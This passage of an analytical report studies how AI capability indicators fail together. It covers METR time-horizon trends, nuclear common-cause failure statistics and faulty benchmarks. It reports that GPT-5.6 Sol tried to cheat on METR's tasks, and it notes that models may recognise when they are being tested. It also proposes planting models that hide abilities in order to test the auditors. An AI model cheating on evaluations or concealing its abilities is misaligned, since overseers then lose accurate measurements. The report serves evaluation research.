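| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | Recent trend | Apparently METR |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | Recent trend | Apparently METR |
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks | 4.7 months | From late 2024 | AISI |
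| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | From 2024 | Lyptus Research |

Nine estimates therefore rest on three sets of test results. New analyses of METR's data can improve an estimate without adding a source, so two recent papers belong in METR's cluster. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and predicted held-out results better. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits trends to METR's horizons, and its uncertainty bands reflect the choice of models but not the choice of tasks.

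### Pooling two versions of one estimate

METR's two suites show how little an overlapping estimate can add. For models released since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days (129 to 211) and the new one 131 days (107 to 161). On a logarithmic scale, these intervals imply standard errors of about 0.126 and 0.104.

If the estimates were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.082. If their errors correlated at 0.8, the standard error of the average would be 0.109, slightly worse than using the new suite alone. The multivariate method would then give the old estimate 7% of the weight, and the standard error would remain at 0.104 (own arithmetic). The 0.8 is an assumption, but the large overlap in tasks and models makes a high correlation plausible.

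To discount redundancy within its suite, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family (METR, 2026). Sixteen related tasks therefore count as four. Under the effective-size formula, that discount would be correct if the tasks' errors correlated at 0.2. For a family of four, which counts as two, the correlation would have to be 0.33 (own arithmetic). METR's rule is thus a compromise between counting every task fully and counting each family once, not an estimate of how strongly the tasks' errors correlate.

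### Three clusters behind six recent estimates

Six of the figures describe roughly the period since 2024: METR's 89 days, AISI's reading of METR's results, the AI Futures Project's range, Anthropic's figure, and the two sets of cybersecurity results. The next calculation converts them to days, using the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and averages them on a logarithmic scale. It weights estimates within a cluster equally because most lack comparable standard errors.

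| Own arithmetic | Pooled doubling time | 95% interval | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent estimates | 128 days | 102 to 161 days | 5 |
| Three clusters: METR, AISI, Lyptus | 142 days | 86 to 234 days | 2 |
| Two clusters: software, cybersecurity | 135 days | 19 to 948 days | 1 |

The bottom row treats the two sets of cybersecurity results as one cluster, in case their shared subject or similar methods give them common errors. Its interval is very wide because two clusters are too few to show how much clusters vary, so the width is not evidence that AI capabilities might be doubling only every two and a half years. Even the three-cluster interval has too few degrees of freedom to pass Fisher and Tipton's test, so neither should serve as a confidence interval in a decision about AI policy.

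If four more analysts refit METR's data and each got 125 days, counting all ten estimates as independent would shrink the interval to 113 to 143 days. Grouping them into three clusters would give 92 to 226 days, nearly as wide as before (own arithmetic). Counting the estimates as independent would therefore make the result look much more certain, even though nobody had tested another AI model.

The estimated doubling time can change considerably with the set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with its own estimates of task length. Over late 2023 and 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the benchmark's time estimates may be too low for easier tasks. Adding the 70 days as a fourth cluster would give a pooled doubling time of 119 days and an interval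 from 64 to 221, with only three degrees of freedom (own arithmetic).

### Do the estimates measure the same quantity?

Pooling makes sense only if the average estimates a clearly defined quantity. METR's doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024 could both be right if progress has sped up, but their geometric mean, 132 days, would describe neither period. The average also depends on the scale, since a plain average gives 143 days and averaging the number of doublings per year gives 122 (own arithmetic).

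A meta-regression with starting year as a predictor could estimate how the doubling time changed, but it would have too few clusters to separate a real acceleration from a feature of METR's tasks. Most estimates with different starting years come from METR, and the recent models it tested appear in both its long and short series.

Success thresholds also differ. AISI's doubling times of 4.2 and 4.7 months use the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, whereas METR's headline figures use 50%. The choice of threshold may have little effect on the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days for the two thresholds. It has a larger effect on the time horizons themselves, which were four to six times shorter at 80%.

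Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time outside this range. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness affects every doubling time based on METR's tasks.

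### Using meta-analysis for AI indicators

Like the studies of AI judges, these methods need no record of missed catastrophes, but they require a common scale, usable standard errors and enough independent sources.

Combining the indicators in the example portfolio requires converting their task lengths, percentages and index points into estimates of one quantity, such as the change in AI's rate of progress. Their published uncertainty ranges may not provide comparable standard errors either. METR's intervals reflect uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts. AISI reports that its doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but this range does not include uncertainty about the tasks. Weighting by these ranges would give AISI's estimate extra weight because its range omits a source of error.

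The portfolio also has too few sources for robust variance estimation. It contains only two groups of indicators, and developer-controlled access could affect both. Averaging within each group, with a sensitivity analysis over several assumed correlations, is more defensible than reporting a robust standard error with at most one degree of freedom.

Pooling cannot remove a bias that all sources share. Estimates of how long the longest tasks take may share one, because few of them come from timing people. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has few for its six longest. METR concluded in March that it had probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting this could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a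 reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

If AISI and Lyptus overestimated their longest tasks in the same way, all three sources would make recent progress look too fast, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

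## What can be inferred from zero observed failures

Nobody has recorded a case in which all AI indicators failed to warn of an approaching catastrophe. This is reassuring only to the extent that the indicators have had chances to fail. There is some reason to trust a smoke alarm that has sounded at 20 kitchen fires, but no such reason to trust one that has hung for years in a house that has never had a fire.

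"These six indicators have never all missed together" can describe three different histories:

- The condition occurred several times, and every indicator sounded each time.
- The condition occurred several times, and some indicators missed it, but at least one always sounded.
- The condition has never occurred, so no indicator has had a chance to miss it.

Catastrophic AI risk most closely resembles the case in which the monitored condition has never occurred. Weekly readings taken while the condition is absent can reveal false alarms but not misses, so even ten years of quiet readings include no tests of whether the indicators would detect it.

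### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

Write π for the probability of a joint miss when the condition holds. If the condition has held in N independent cases, the chance that none of them produced a joint miss is (1 − π)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small π the logarithm of 1 − π is about −π. The limit is therefore close to 3/N, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

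| Real tests without a joint miss (own arithmetic) | 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Undefined |
| 1 | 95% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

With no tests, (1 − π)⁰ is 1 for every π, so no value of π can be ruled out. With 20 tests, the upper limit of 14% means that if π were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Concluding that π is below 14% with 95% probability would also require a prior.

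These limits are high compared with the probabilities people want to support. In the example portfolio, the naive calculation gave a joint miss probability of 0.0064%. Lowering the upper limit to that level would take about 47,000 real tests without a joint miss. Lowering it to 2.0%, the figure for a beta factor of 0.10, would take 149 such tests (own arithmetic).

Twenty tests also do little to distinguish between the models of dependence. The probability of seeing no joint miss in twenty tests is 99.9% if the six indicators are independent, 54% under the beta-binomial model and 16% under the common-shock model fitted to the same correlation (own arithmetic). After such a run, someone who initially thought independence and the beta-binomial model equally likely would still give the beta-binomial model a probability of about 35%.

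The bound assumes 20 independent cases. If the cases were 20 AI models built from four base models, and models with the same base always gave the same result, the analyst would have only four independent tests, and the bound would be 53%.

The upper limit also assumes that people find out about joint misses. If any of the six indicators raises an alarm, someone investigates and records the case, but if all six miss, the case may never be discovered. If people discover every case with an alarm but only half of the joint misses, twenty known cases without a joint miss give an upper limit of 24% on the rate of joint misses, instead of 14%. If people never discover joint misses, the limit is 100% (own arithmetic). METR suspected that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which shows how such a case could stay unsettled.

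### What a clean record implies about dependence

A record without any misses looks like good news about shared faults. In one simple model it is mild evidence that shared faults exist.

Take two indicators under the common-shock model, and suppose that the analyst already knows from other experience that each misses with probability p. The chance that neither misses in a given case is

(1 − p)² / (1 − βp)

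The probability of observing zero failures rises with β, because two independent indicators have two chances to fail in each case, whereas two that always fail together have only one.

| β (own arithmetic, p = 0.1) | Chance of no misses in 20 cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 12% |

A clean record favours full dependence over independence by about 8 to 1. If the analyst began with every value of β equally likely, the clean record would make a joint miss look more likely, raising the expected value of β from 0.50 to 0.66 and the expected shock probability from 5.0% to 6.6% (own arithmetic).

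This strange result depends on treating p as known. Fixing p also fixes the expected number of misses, so fewer cases with a single miss must mean more cases with two. In practice, an analyst who saw no misses in 20 cases would start to doubt that p was 0.1. Suppose that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01, and that the indicators are equally likely to be independent or fully dependent. The same record then favours dependence by only 1.4 to 1. The estimated chance of a joint miss falls from 3.0% to 1.3%, because the record is mainly evidence for the lower value of p (own arithmetic).

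Records of misses by single indicators are more informative. One case in which only one of the two indicators missed would rule out full dependence. If p is known to be 0.1, four such cases among the 20 would favour independence over a β of 0.5 by about 6 to 1 (own arithmetic).

In the alpha-factor model, which describes what share of failure events disable one, two or more components, a clean record has no effect on the estimated shares. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, set out the standard calculation. The analyst's prior for the alpha factors is a Dirichlet distribution, a family of distributions for shares that add up to 1. It has a prior mean tₖ for each share and a weight s. After N failure events, of which nₖ disabled exactly k components, the estimate is

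αₖ = (nₖ + s·tₖ) / (N + s)

The weight s acts like s imaginary failure events that the analyst has already seen. N counts only real failure events, so a thousand successful pump starts add nothing to it. If N is zero, the posterior equals the prior.

Analysts estimate the overall failure rate separately, and a record with no failures does lower it. Suppose an engineer expects 0.02 failures per pump per year and gives this expectation the weight of ten years' experience. After ten years without a failure, the estimate falls to 0.01. Because the alpha factors have not changed, the estimated rate of joint failures also halves (own arithmetic).

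The two models differ here mainly because analysts use them differently. If each of m pumps fails at a known rate λ, failure events occur at the rate mλ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ), so a decade without failures is more probable when pumps tend to fail together (own derivation). The standard alpha-factor calculation uses only the failure events that occurred, so it leaves out this evidence. The omission matters little when the failure rate is uncertain.

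### Borrowing from other components

A nuclear plant that has had no joint failures still needs alpha factors for its risk assessment. Analysts usually start from a generic prior based on pooled failures from many plants. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains a failure database with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, builds these priors. The data for 1997 to 2015 contain 268 common-cause events and the equivalent of about 7,493 independent failures.

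| Components in the group | Mean share of failure events that disable all of them | Weight of the prior in failure events (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 23 |
| 3 | 0.47% | 59 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 93 |
| 6 | 0.048% | 229 |

The prior for six components has the same weight as 229 failure events, so a plant would need 229 events of its own for its data to have equal influence. But the prior contains the equivalent of only 0.11 events that disabled all six components, so observing one such event would raise the mean estimate for total failure tenfold, from 0.048% to 0.48% (own arithmetic).

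The priors also depend more on judgement than their decimal places suggest. Few events involve groups of exactly six, so the analysts convert partial failures in groups of other sizes, estimating how many of six components the same cause would have disabled. They treat complete failures separately, fitting a curve to the share of common-cause events that disabled the whole group. For groups of six, the database has five complete failures, and the curve gives 3.0. The estimate of 0.048% uses 4.2 complete failures, 3.0 from the curve and 1.2 from converted partial failures. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the curve in an earlier white paper on the method, so they chose a different formula.

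Their worked update concerns pumps that fail to start. It uses an older prior for pairs of components, with a mean of 4.1% and a weight of about 11 events. The database held the equivalent of 462.4 failure events for these pumps, of which 7.25 disabled both. (The counts are not whole numbers because analysts give partial credit to ambiguous events and convert between group sizes.) The posterior mean is

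(0.43 + 7.25) / (10.7 + 462.4) = 1.62%

The data alone give 1.57%, and the newer prior in the table would give 1.59%. The choice of prior hardly matters with hundreds of failures, but with none, the older prior would give an estimate of 4.1% and the newer one 2.0% (own arithmetic).

The choice of prior has mattered far more for larger groups. Under the prior based on data from 1980 to 1995, the mean share of events that disable all six components was 1.23%, about 26 times the figure in the table (own arithmetic). Common-cause events became less frequent over those decades, but analysts also changed their assumptions. In 2003, for example, they found that the recommended maximum of 0.85 for a factor used in converting failures to larger groups was very conservative, and lowered it to 0.50. An analyst who had applied the original prior to a new kind of equipment and then seen no failures would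 have had no reason to revise it.

Even experts may not know which prior they are using. Ma and colleagues found that the laboratory's software still applied the 2005 priors in updates that printed the 2007 priors.

Using a generic prior means assuming that the pooled components resemble the new one. While developing these generic priors, the laboratory's analysts found that different types of component can have drastically different alpha factors. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) therefore provides separate priors for five types. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses only the most recent 15 years of data so that the estimates reflect recent performance, according to Idaho National Laboratory's web page *CCF Parameter Estimates*.

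Narrower pools are more relevant but contain fewer failures. The white paper behind the older method advised analysts to group similar components on engineering grounds, but not to divide the data so finely that too few events remained. Almost any division of the data on AI indicators would leave too few events in each group.

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors are a closer parallel to AI. They share some component types with water-cooled reactors, and analysts can take alpha factors for those from international databases. But many of their components are unique, and the fleet is too small to have produced much experience with them. British analysts have developed a Bayesian method for these components, for which even comparable prior data are sparse.

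### Priors that claim to know little

An analyst with no good pool of failures might look for a prior that assumes as little as possible. Kelly and Atwood proposed a constrained noninformative prior for the alpha factors. The analyst specifies the mean shares, and the prior is otherwise as spread out as possible. When most failures affect one component, the weight is roughly

s = 1 / [2(1 − t₁)]

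where t₁ is the expected share of single failures.

Troffaes and colleagues use an example with four components. The analyst expects 95% of failure events to disable one component, 3% two, 1.5% three and 0.5% all four, and gives this expectation the same weight as 10 observed events. The plant then has 36 failure events, of which 35 disable one component and one disables two. The estimated share of events that disable all four falls to 0.05 / 46, or 0.11%. A uniform prior, which treats every combination of shares as equally likely, gives 1 / 40, or 2.5%, from the same events. The two estimates differ by a factor of 23 (own arithmetic), although both priors are arguably neutral. Troffaes and colleagues call the variation between priors "somewhat alarming".

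With no failure events, the constrained prior would give 0.5% and the uniform prior 25%. The constrained prior is "noninformative" about everything except the mean, so it is little help when the analyst wants to know the mean.

### Reporting a range over many priors

Troffaes and colleagues propose using a set of priors instead of a single one. They adapt Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, in which the analyst gives a range for each expected share and a range for the weight s. They apply the update formula to every prior in the set and report the lowest and highest results.

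The analyst can choose the range for s by imagining future data. The upper value is the number of single failures it would take to halve their highest estimate for multiple failures. The lower value is the number of multiple failures it would take to halve their lowest estimate for single ones. Troffaes and colleagues suggest 10 and 1, since a cautious analyst lowers an estimate of joint failure slowly but raises it quickly. In their example, fixing s at 2, a common choice in other applications, made the estimate for all four components failing together fall too quickly, to about 0.03% after 36 events without such a failure. Using the range for s gives 0.014% to 0.11%.

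For the example portfolio, suppose an analyst thinks that all six indicators would miss in between 1% and 30% of the episodes in which any of them misses. The weight ranges from 1 to 10.

| Episodes with at least one miss (own arithmetic) | Estimated share in which all six miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 30% |
| Ten, none with all six | 0.09% to 15% |
| One, with all six | 10% to 65% |

With no episodes, the analyst gets back the range they put in. An analyst who gave no range would get 0% to 100%. Ten episodes without a joint miss halve the upper end, while a single joint miss would raise the lower end to 10%.

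Using a range of priors instead of one shows how much is unknown. If a decision would be the same at 1% and at 30%, the missing data do not matter for it. If the decision would change, choosing a prior does not settle the question, and a single estimate would have hidden this.

### Taking the worst prior that fits a stated belief

Conservative Bayesian inference, which software reliability researchers developed for systems that must almost never fail, requires even less from the analyst, who states one or two beliefs they are willing to defend. The method then finds whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

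Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the joint miss probability is at most 1%, and declines to say anything more. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1%, the highest value the belief allows, and the other 10% at some larger value y. After N real tests without a joint miss, the expected joint miss probability is

[0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99ᴺ + 0.1 × y(1 − y)ᴺ] / [0.9 × 0.99ᴺ + 0.1 × (1 − y)ᴺ]

and the method uses whichever y makes this largest.

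With no tests, the worst y is 100%, so the result is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. The result falls to 3.6% after one test and 1.2% after 20. After 20 tests the worst y is only 5.9%, because a much larger value would very probably have caused a joint miss by then. Further tests can never bring the result below 1%, because the worst prior puts no probability on a joint miss rate lower than the analyst claimed (own arithmetic).

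The first few tests help most because they rule out the extreme possibilities that dominate the result. This is a strong reason to find even a few real cases, although five tests look almost useless when judged by the zero-failure bound.

Knowing how often each indicator misses also helps, because all six cannot miss together more often than the best one misses. If the portfolio's assumption that each indicator misses 20% of the time is correct, y cannot exceed 20%, and the result with no joint tests falls from 10.9% to 2.9% (own arithmetic). But the analyst still has to justify both the 20% and the original 90% confidence. The method does not provide a way to justify the 90%, and without joint tests the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

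### Which reference class fits AI indicators?

A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. For AI indicators, the two candidates with usable numbers are engineered components and panels of language models, and they lead to very different answers.

Kohli's nine judges can be compared directly with Ma and colleagues' nine nuclear components. At least one judge was wrong on 710 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of those 710, or 7.2%. The corresponding mean for the nuclear components is 0.0023%, about 3,000 times lower. The judges' high error rates explain little of this difference, since nine independent judges who were wrong as often would all have been wrong on only about 0.004% of the items with any error (own arithmetic).

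The case for borrowing engineering data is that they cover decades of real failures in safety equipment. Two analysts classify every event in the American database, another checks the results against experience, and outside experts review them. The database also records causes, so someone analyzing AI indicators could leave out those that cannot apply. Internal faults such as wear produced 61 common-cause events and the equivalent of 2,855 independent failures, or 2.1 per 100. All other causes, including design and human error, produced 4.5 per 100 (own arithmetic). Benchmarks do not wear out as mechanical parts do, so the higher figure is probably the better starting point.

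But leaving out internal faults raises the overall ratio only from 3.6 to 4.5 per 100 (own arithmetic), and the remaining differences are harder to remove. Plant designers work to prevent common-cause failures, regulators require tests, and staff repair faults when they find them. The low shares in the database are partly the result of this effort, and nobody has yet done the same for AI indicators. AI developers may also have reasons to withhold the most alarming readings, and an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, problems that do not arise with pumps and valves. The laboratory's move to separate priors suggests that experience with valves is a doubtful guide to pumps, and if so, it is a much weaker guide to benchmarks.

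Language-model panels use the relevant technology, and researchers can measure their shared errors without waiting for a rare accident. But the panels leave out secrecy, selective publication and badly chosen alarm levels, which could make estimates based on them too optimistic. Kohli included items on which people disagree, which makes shared errors more common and biases the estimates in the other direction. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

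The next table applies each choice to the example portfolio before anyone has run a real test. Each indicator misses 20% of the time except in the bottom row. The nuclear figure is a rough conversion, because the alpha-factor model assumes failure rates far below 20%.

| Assumption about dependence (own arithmetic) | Chance that all six miss |
|---|---|
| Nuclear prior for six components | About 0.06% |
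| Kohli's correlation, with smoothly varying difficulty | 3.0% |
| Kohli's correlation, with a common shock | 8.9% |
| 90% confidence that the chance is at most 1%, worst prior | 2.9% |
| None, beyond the individual miss rate | Up to 20% |
| None, and individual miss rates unknown | Up to 100% |

Averaging the nuclear figure with the 3.0% would give about 1.5%, which mostly reflects the higher number and so is less of a compromise than it looks. If 20 real tests then produced no joint miss, the weight on the nuclear figure would rise only from 50% to about 64%, and the average would fall to 1.1% (own arithmetic). Those 20 tests would be a far better record than anyone has for catastrophic AI risk, but they would still leave the dispute over which reference class to use largely open.

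The panel figures seem the safer starting point for indicators that depend on AI graders, and the nuclear prior is hard to defend except as a low extreme. For the other indicators, a range is easier to justify than a single number. A developer who claims that six quiet indicators put the chance of a missed danger below one in a thousand is relying on the nuclear row of the table, and should have to explain why AI benchmarks would fail together as rarely as well-maintained pumps do.

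## Using partial failures and planted errors as data

AI measurements have often gone wrong in small ways. Test makers have marked correct answers wrong, models have seen test problems during training, and evaluators have made mistakes when fitting curves. None of these errors is known to have hidden a disaster, but they are evidence about how indicators fail, much as a pump that starts slowly is evidence about pumps that don't start at all.

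Testers can also plant errors. Because they built the case themselves, they know the right answer and can record which indicators get it wrong.

### Impact vectors

In a nuclear plant, the pumps in a group rarely all fail at once. More often, one pump is broken and another is in poor condition. Counting only the cases where every pump failed would waste most of this information, while counting every worn pump as a failure would exaggerate the danger.

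The impact vector is a compromise between the two. According to Ma and colleagues, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures guide introduced it in 1988. For one event, it lists the probability that no components failed, that one failed, that two failed, and so on. Analysts work it out from three weights between 0 and 1:

- Degradation (d) is how close each component came to failing.
- Timing (t) is how likely it is that the failures were close enough together to matter at the same moment.
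- Shared cause (s) is how confident the analyst is that one cause explains them all.

In an example with invented values, someone fills three pumps with the wrong lubricant. Pump A won't start, pump B runs at low pressure and pump C shows slight wear, so an analyst sets d at 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Staff find the problems in tests several weeks apart, so t is 0.5. All three pumps get the same lubricant, so s is 1.

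The analyst first treats the degradation weights as separate probabilities of failure. Pump A has certainly failed, and the chance that it failed alone is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The chance that all three failed is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. That leaves 0.50 for exactly two. The analyst then multiplies by t × s, which is 0.5, to get the common-cause part.

| Pumps failed (own arithmetic) | Probability from degradation alone | Common-cause part |
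|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The remaining weight of 0.5 covers the possibility that the failures were unrelated. It adds 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.80, to the count of single failures. In total, the event counts as 1.025 single failures, 0.25 of a double failure and 0.025 of a triple one (own arithmetic).

Guidance from the NRC, the American regulator, describes how staff gather and code events in this way. The database adds up the fractions, and analysts can use the totals to update the generic priors. Forty events like the one with the lubricant would count as one complete failure of all three pumps, even if the three had never failed together. If the analyst had judged pump C's wear at 0.3 instead of 0.1, about 13 such events would have been enough (own arithmetic). Ma and colleagues acknowledge that coding depends on engineering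 judgement, since analysts can interpret the same event report differently.

### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and a model cannot see the tests its code must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution did not need, and in 26 they checked for features missing from the problem description. The counts of 82, 49 and 26 are calculated from the published percentages.

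These faults make scores too low. If a model could solve none of the 82 problems, its score could not exceed 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found a fault that makes scores too high. All the models it probed, from three developers, had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The two errors can partly cancel in a single score. A model that scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound problems if it passed none of the flawed ones, but only 89% if it also passed 31 of the flawed ones (own arithmetic).

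This benchmark also had something close to a joint miss earlier. Before releasing it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently check each of 1,699 candidate problems for these kinds of faults. At least 82 flawed problems still passed. If one objection was enough to exclude a problem, and every excluded problem was flawed, the reviewers let through about 6.4% of the flawed problems. If they had worked independently and equally well, each must have missed 40% of the flaws (own arithmetic). It seems more likely that some flaws were hard for everyone to see, although the later reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard.

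OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers put the number at 249.

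Models can pass some broken tasks. The engineers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was a test so weak that incomplete work could pass. A model that passed only these tasks and the sound ones could have scored at most about 75%. The record was 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers considered broken in some other way (own arithmetic). It may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the solutions before.

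### Coding errors in mathematics scores and time horizons

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by the time the corrected version appeared in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, out of an original 350 (a total calculated for this report).

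According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar. The errors were largely a shared bias, so anyone who checked whether the old benchmark ranked models sensibly would have found little wrong with it.

Earlier corrections show how such an error can be found. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem with a mistake in its wording, for which several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. When many models agree on an answer that the key rejects, the key is worth rechecking. But the panels of AI judges also agreed on many wrong answers, so agreement alone cannot show whether the models or the key are wrong.

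METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026, METR reported a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Fixing the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The effect on the trend was probably small. If the fix lowered the last horizon in a two-year series by the full 20% and left the first unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93 days (own arithmetic).

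OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a larger problem because it tried to cheat on some of METR's tasks. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

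METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap corresponds to about a year and a half of progress (own arithmetic). An alarm set at 40 hours would have sounded under the other two methods but not under the standard one.

METR turned to the long-term trend and to other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. This was reasonable, but it made METR's judgement less independent of OpenAI. Anyone who treats the benchmark scores and METR's judgement as separate evidence counts some of the same results twice.

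### Inherited faults and shared causes

An inherited fault passes from one indicator to another that uses its results, while a common cause affects two indicators separately. The beta factor should cover only common causes, since analysts can model inherited faults directly. The table gives this report's own coding of the cases.

| Case | Effect on readings | Who inherits it | Common cause with other indicators | Certainty of the coding |
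|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | Too low | The 70-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues derived from it, and any composite index that includes it | SWE-bench Pro, through the way both were built | High that the tests were faulty, low on whether they would have silenced an alarm |
| Exposure to its solutions | Too high | The same | Other tests that use public code | High that exposure occurred, low on its size |
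| Faults in SWE-bench Pro | Mostly too low, sometimes too high | Any composite index that includes it | SWE-bench Verified | Moderate, since two reviews gave 27% and 34% |
| Errors in FrontierMath | Too low | Any composite index that includes it | None established | High |
| METR's curve-fitting mistake | Too high | Doubling times that use the uncorrected horizons | None established | High |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | Trends that include the model | Possibly any test that allows cheating | Low |

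A fault in one test can affect every composite index that includes it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores on an overall capabilities index and on separate versions for mathematics and software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index by two points and also leads in mathematics, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software. Because the overall lead is so small, a fault in a few mathematics tests could change which model comes first if it affected some models more than others.

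The clearest common cause in the table links the two coding benchmarks. Both take their tasks from the history of software projects. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. Switching from one benchmark to the other did not remove this fault because both were built the same way.

To code this as an impact vector, the analyst needs a degradation weight for each benchmark. For an indicator, this weight should be the probability that the fault keeps the reading below the alarm level when it ought to be above it. That probability differs from the share of broken tasks because it also depends on where the alarm is set. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified could have almost completely blocked an alarm set at 90%, but could only have delayed one set at 70%, since models scored above 70% anyway.

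If the analyst sets both degradation weights at 0.5, the timing weight at 1 and the shared-cause weight at 0.9, the event counts as 0.225 of a double miss and 0.55 of a single miss. Lowering both degradation weights to 0.2 reduces the double-miss count to 0.036, and raising them to 0.9 increases it to 0.73 (own arithmetic). The double-miss count therefore varies by a factor of 20 across weights that reasonable people might choose. For this reason, an analyst should fix the alarm levels before coding any cases and publish the results for both low and high weights.

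Delay also matters when people want early warning. The record score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. At that pace, a fault that lowered scores by 10 points would delay an alarm by six weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, scores had risen by only one point a month over the previous six months, so the same fault would delay an alarm by ten months (own arithmetic).

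### Planting errors with known answers

The number of errors that nobody found remains unknown. Both reviews of SWE-bench Pro examined only the 286 tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so they missed any broken task that the filter overlooked. If 10% of the other 445 tasks were broken, the share of broken tasks would rise from 34% to 40% (own arithmetic).

Testers could fill this gap by adding 50 tasks with known faults to the benchmark and counting how many the filter flags. If it flagged 45, it would catch about 90% of such faults, and the testers could scale the engineers' count of 249 up to an estimated true total of about 277, or 38% of tasks (own arithmetic). They should also add sound tasks, because a filter that flags everything would catch every planted fault.

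The same approach works for whole indicators. Safety researchers already train models with hidden behaviours to see whether auditors can find them. To measure dependence between indicators, testers would need to run every indicator on the same set of models:

1. Choose an ability and establish through thorough trials which models have it.
2. Make some models that have the ability but hide it, and others from which training has removed it.
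3. Fix every indicator's alarm level in advance.
4. Run the indicators without telling the people who operate them which models are which.
5. Record every result for every model, not just each indicator's overall accuracy.

Models with a hidden ability reveal misses and models without the ability reveal false alarms, so testers can estimate a separate correlation for each.

Step 5 is easy to neglect. Suppose two indicators each miss 10 of 50 models with a hidden ability. If they miss the same 10, the second indicator adds no detections. If they have no misses in common, together they catch all 50. A report that gives only each indicator's 80% detection rate doesn't show which of these happened.

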